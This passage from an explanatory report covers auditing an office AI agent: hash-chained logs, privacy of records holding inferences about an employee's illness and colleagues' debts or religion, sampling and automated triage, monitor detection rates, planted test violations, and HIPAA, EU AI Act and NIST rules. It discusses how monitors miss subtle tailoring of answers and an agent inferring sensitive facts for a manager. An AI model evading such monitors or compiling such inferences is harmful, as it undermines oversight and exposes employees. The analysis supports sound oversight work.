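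### Protecting the record

The people who run the agent may have reasons to change its record. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different one. Each entry's fingerprint covers the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

Each log entry's fingerprint depends on the entries before it, so if someone alters an entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recompute those fingerprints, so the company should send the latest one to an outside party, perhaps every hour. Anyone can then check the older entries against it, though someone could still rewrite entries added after it was sent.

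*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' records on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar system, BlockA2A, for organisations that don't want any one of them to hold the log. For a single employer, emailing the fingerprints to an auditor would probably be enough. Either method can show that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true or that the gateway recorded everything.

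The record also creates a new privacy problem. It includes the name of Eve's illness, which never appeared in the office texts, and guesses about her colleagues' debts, drinking and religion. It may be the most sensitive database in the company. A reviewer could search it and learn within a minute what the manager needed forty questions to find out.

Several measures reduce the danger. The record can refer to the 300 texts by number and version instead of copying them, as long as the company keeps the old versions. Most reviewers can work with a copy that hides names and conclusions, and open the full entry only with a second person's approval. The company should also log what reviewers read. Attiya and colleagues also mask the list of readers with a random code that ordinary readers don't have, so one reader can't see what another has read. Likewise, the manager shouldn't be able to see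 that a reviewer has opened the file on Eve.

The company may have to erase the claim about Eve, but removing it from a log that nobody may change would break the chain. The company can instead keep the sensitive text in separate storage, where it can be deleted, and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The program should add a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise anyone could guess the deleted text, such as "Eve: probably on dialysis", and check whether its fingerprint matches.

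### Finding time to read it

Somebody then has to read the records, and hospitals already struggle to review simpler ones. If Fabbri and LeFevre's templates left 270,000 of a week's accesses unexplained and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the review would take 4,500 hours, which is a week of full-time work for more than 110 people.

If 500 employees at a company each gave an agent ten tasks a day, reading the records of all 5,000 tasks at three minutes each would take 250 hours a day. Reading a random sample of 2% would take five hours, which one person can manage. If five tasks a day broke the rules, the sample would include one about every ten working days.

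Sampling is better at finding habits than single incidents. If 2% of tasks are sampled, a manager who asks improper questions once a week for fifty weeks has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of having at least one of those tasks sampled, compared with 2% for someone who does it once. The hospital trial of warning emails suggests that telling people they have been caught can prevent many repeats, so finding a habit late still has some value.

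Automated triage could make the same five hours much more productive. Suppose a model reads every record, flags 90% of the improper tasks and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag about 104 tasks a day, including four or five of the five improper ones. The other 100 or so would be false alarms, and a reviewer who sees that many may start approving everything.

Those rates are plausible for a plain statement that Eve is on dialysis, but far too optimistic for subtler influence. Gema and colleagues had a monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, score how much each answer had been adapted to the user's views. It scored an answer that followed those views higher than one that didn't about 72% of the time. If the scores for adapted and unadapted answers follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor this accurate would have to flag about two-thirds of the unadapted answers to catch 90% of the adapted ones.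 Letting the monitor also read the model's reasoning made no detectable difference when the information had come from a tool.

The company can measure its own detection rates by planting test violations, such as sessions in which an invented manager asks about an invented employee's health. If the triage flags 45 of 50, its detection rate for cases like these is probably between 78% and 97%. Random checks of unflagged tasks are a poor substitute. In the example, the triage misses one improper task every two days, and a reviewer who reads 20 of the unflagged tasks each day would find one about every two years. Planted cases can also test whether the human reviewers are still paying attention. They cover only the violations that somebody thought of, so they should include hints and indirect questions as well as obvious violations.

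### What the rules require

The security rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. A separate provision requires them to review the logs regularly. These requirements apply when an agent reads patient files, but the rule doesn't list the fields a log must have, so a hospital could comply without recording any of the agent's conclusions. The rule also generally doesn't cover an employer's rosters and canteen orders, so it wouldn't help Eve.

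The EU's AI Act might require such an audit trail. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and these records must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. High-risk systems include those that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, which could describe the planning office's agent if it helped assign the shifts. The organisation using the system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

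The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar list for office agents would come fairly close to the sample record. The article isn't binding on anyone yet, because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for uses such as employment, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

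NIST's catalogue of security controls is more specific about which fields to record: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or objects involved. That is close to the list in the 1987 guide to audit, and all of it fits on the 10:02 line. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, NIST's cybersecurity centre has since identified the integrity of agents' audit trails as a gap and called for logs that the agents can't tamper with.

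Technical conventions can include more detail, but often don't by default. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has fields for the model, the tools and the amount of text in each call, but makes the text of prompts and replies optional. Many companies have a good reason to leave this option off, because storing that text creates the sensitive database described above. The Singapore Consensus asks for more than any of these rules, but it is voluntary. Its list includes the influence of retrieved information on the agent's decisions, which current attribution methods can only estimate.
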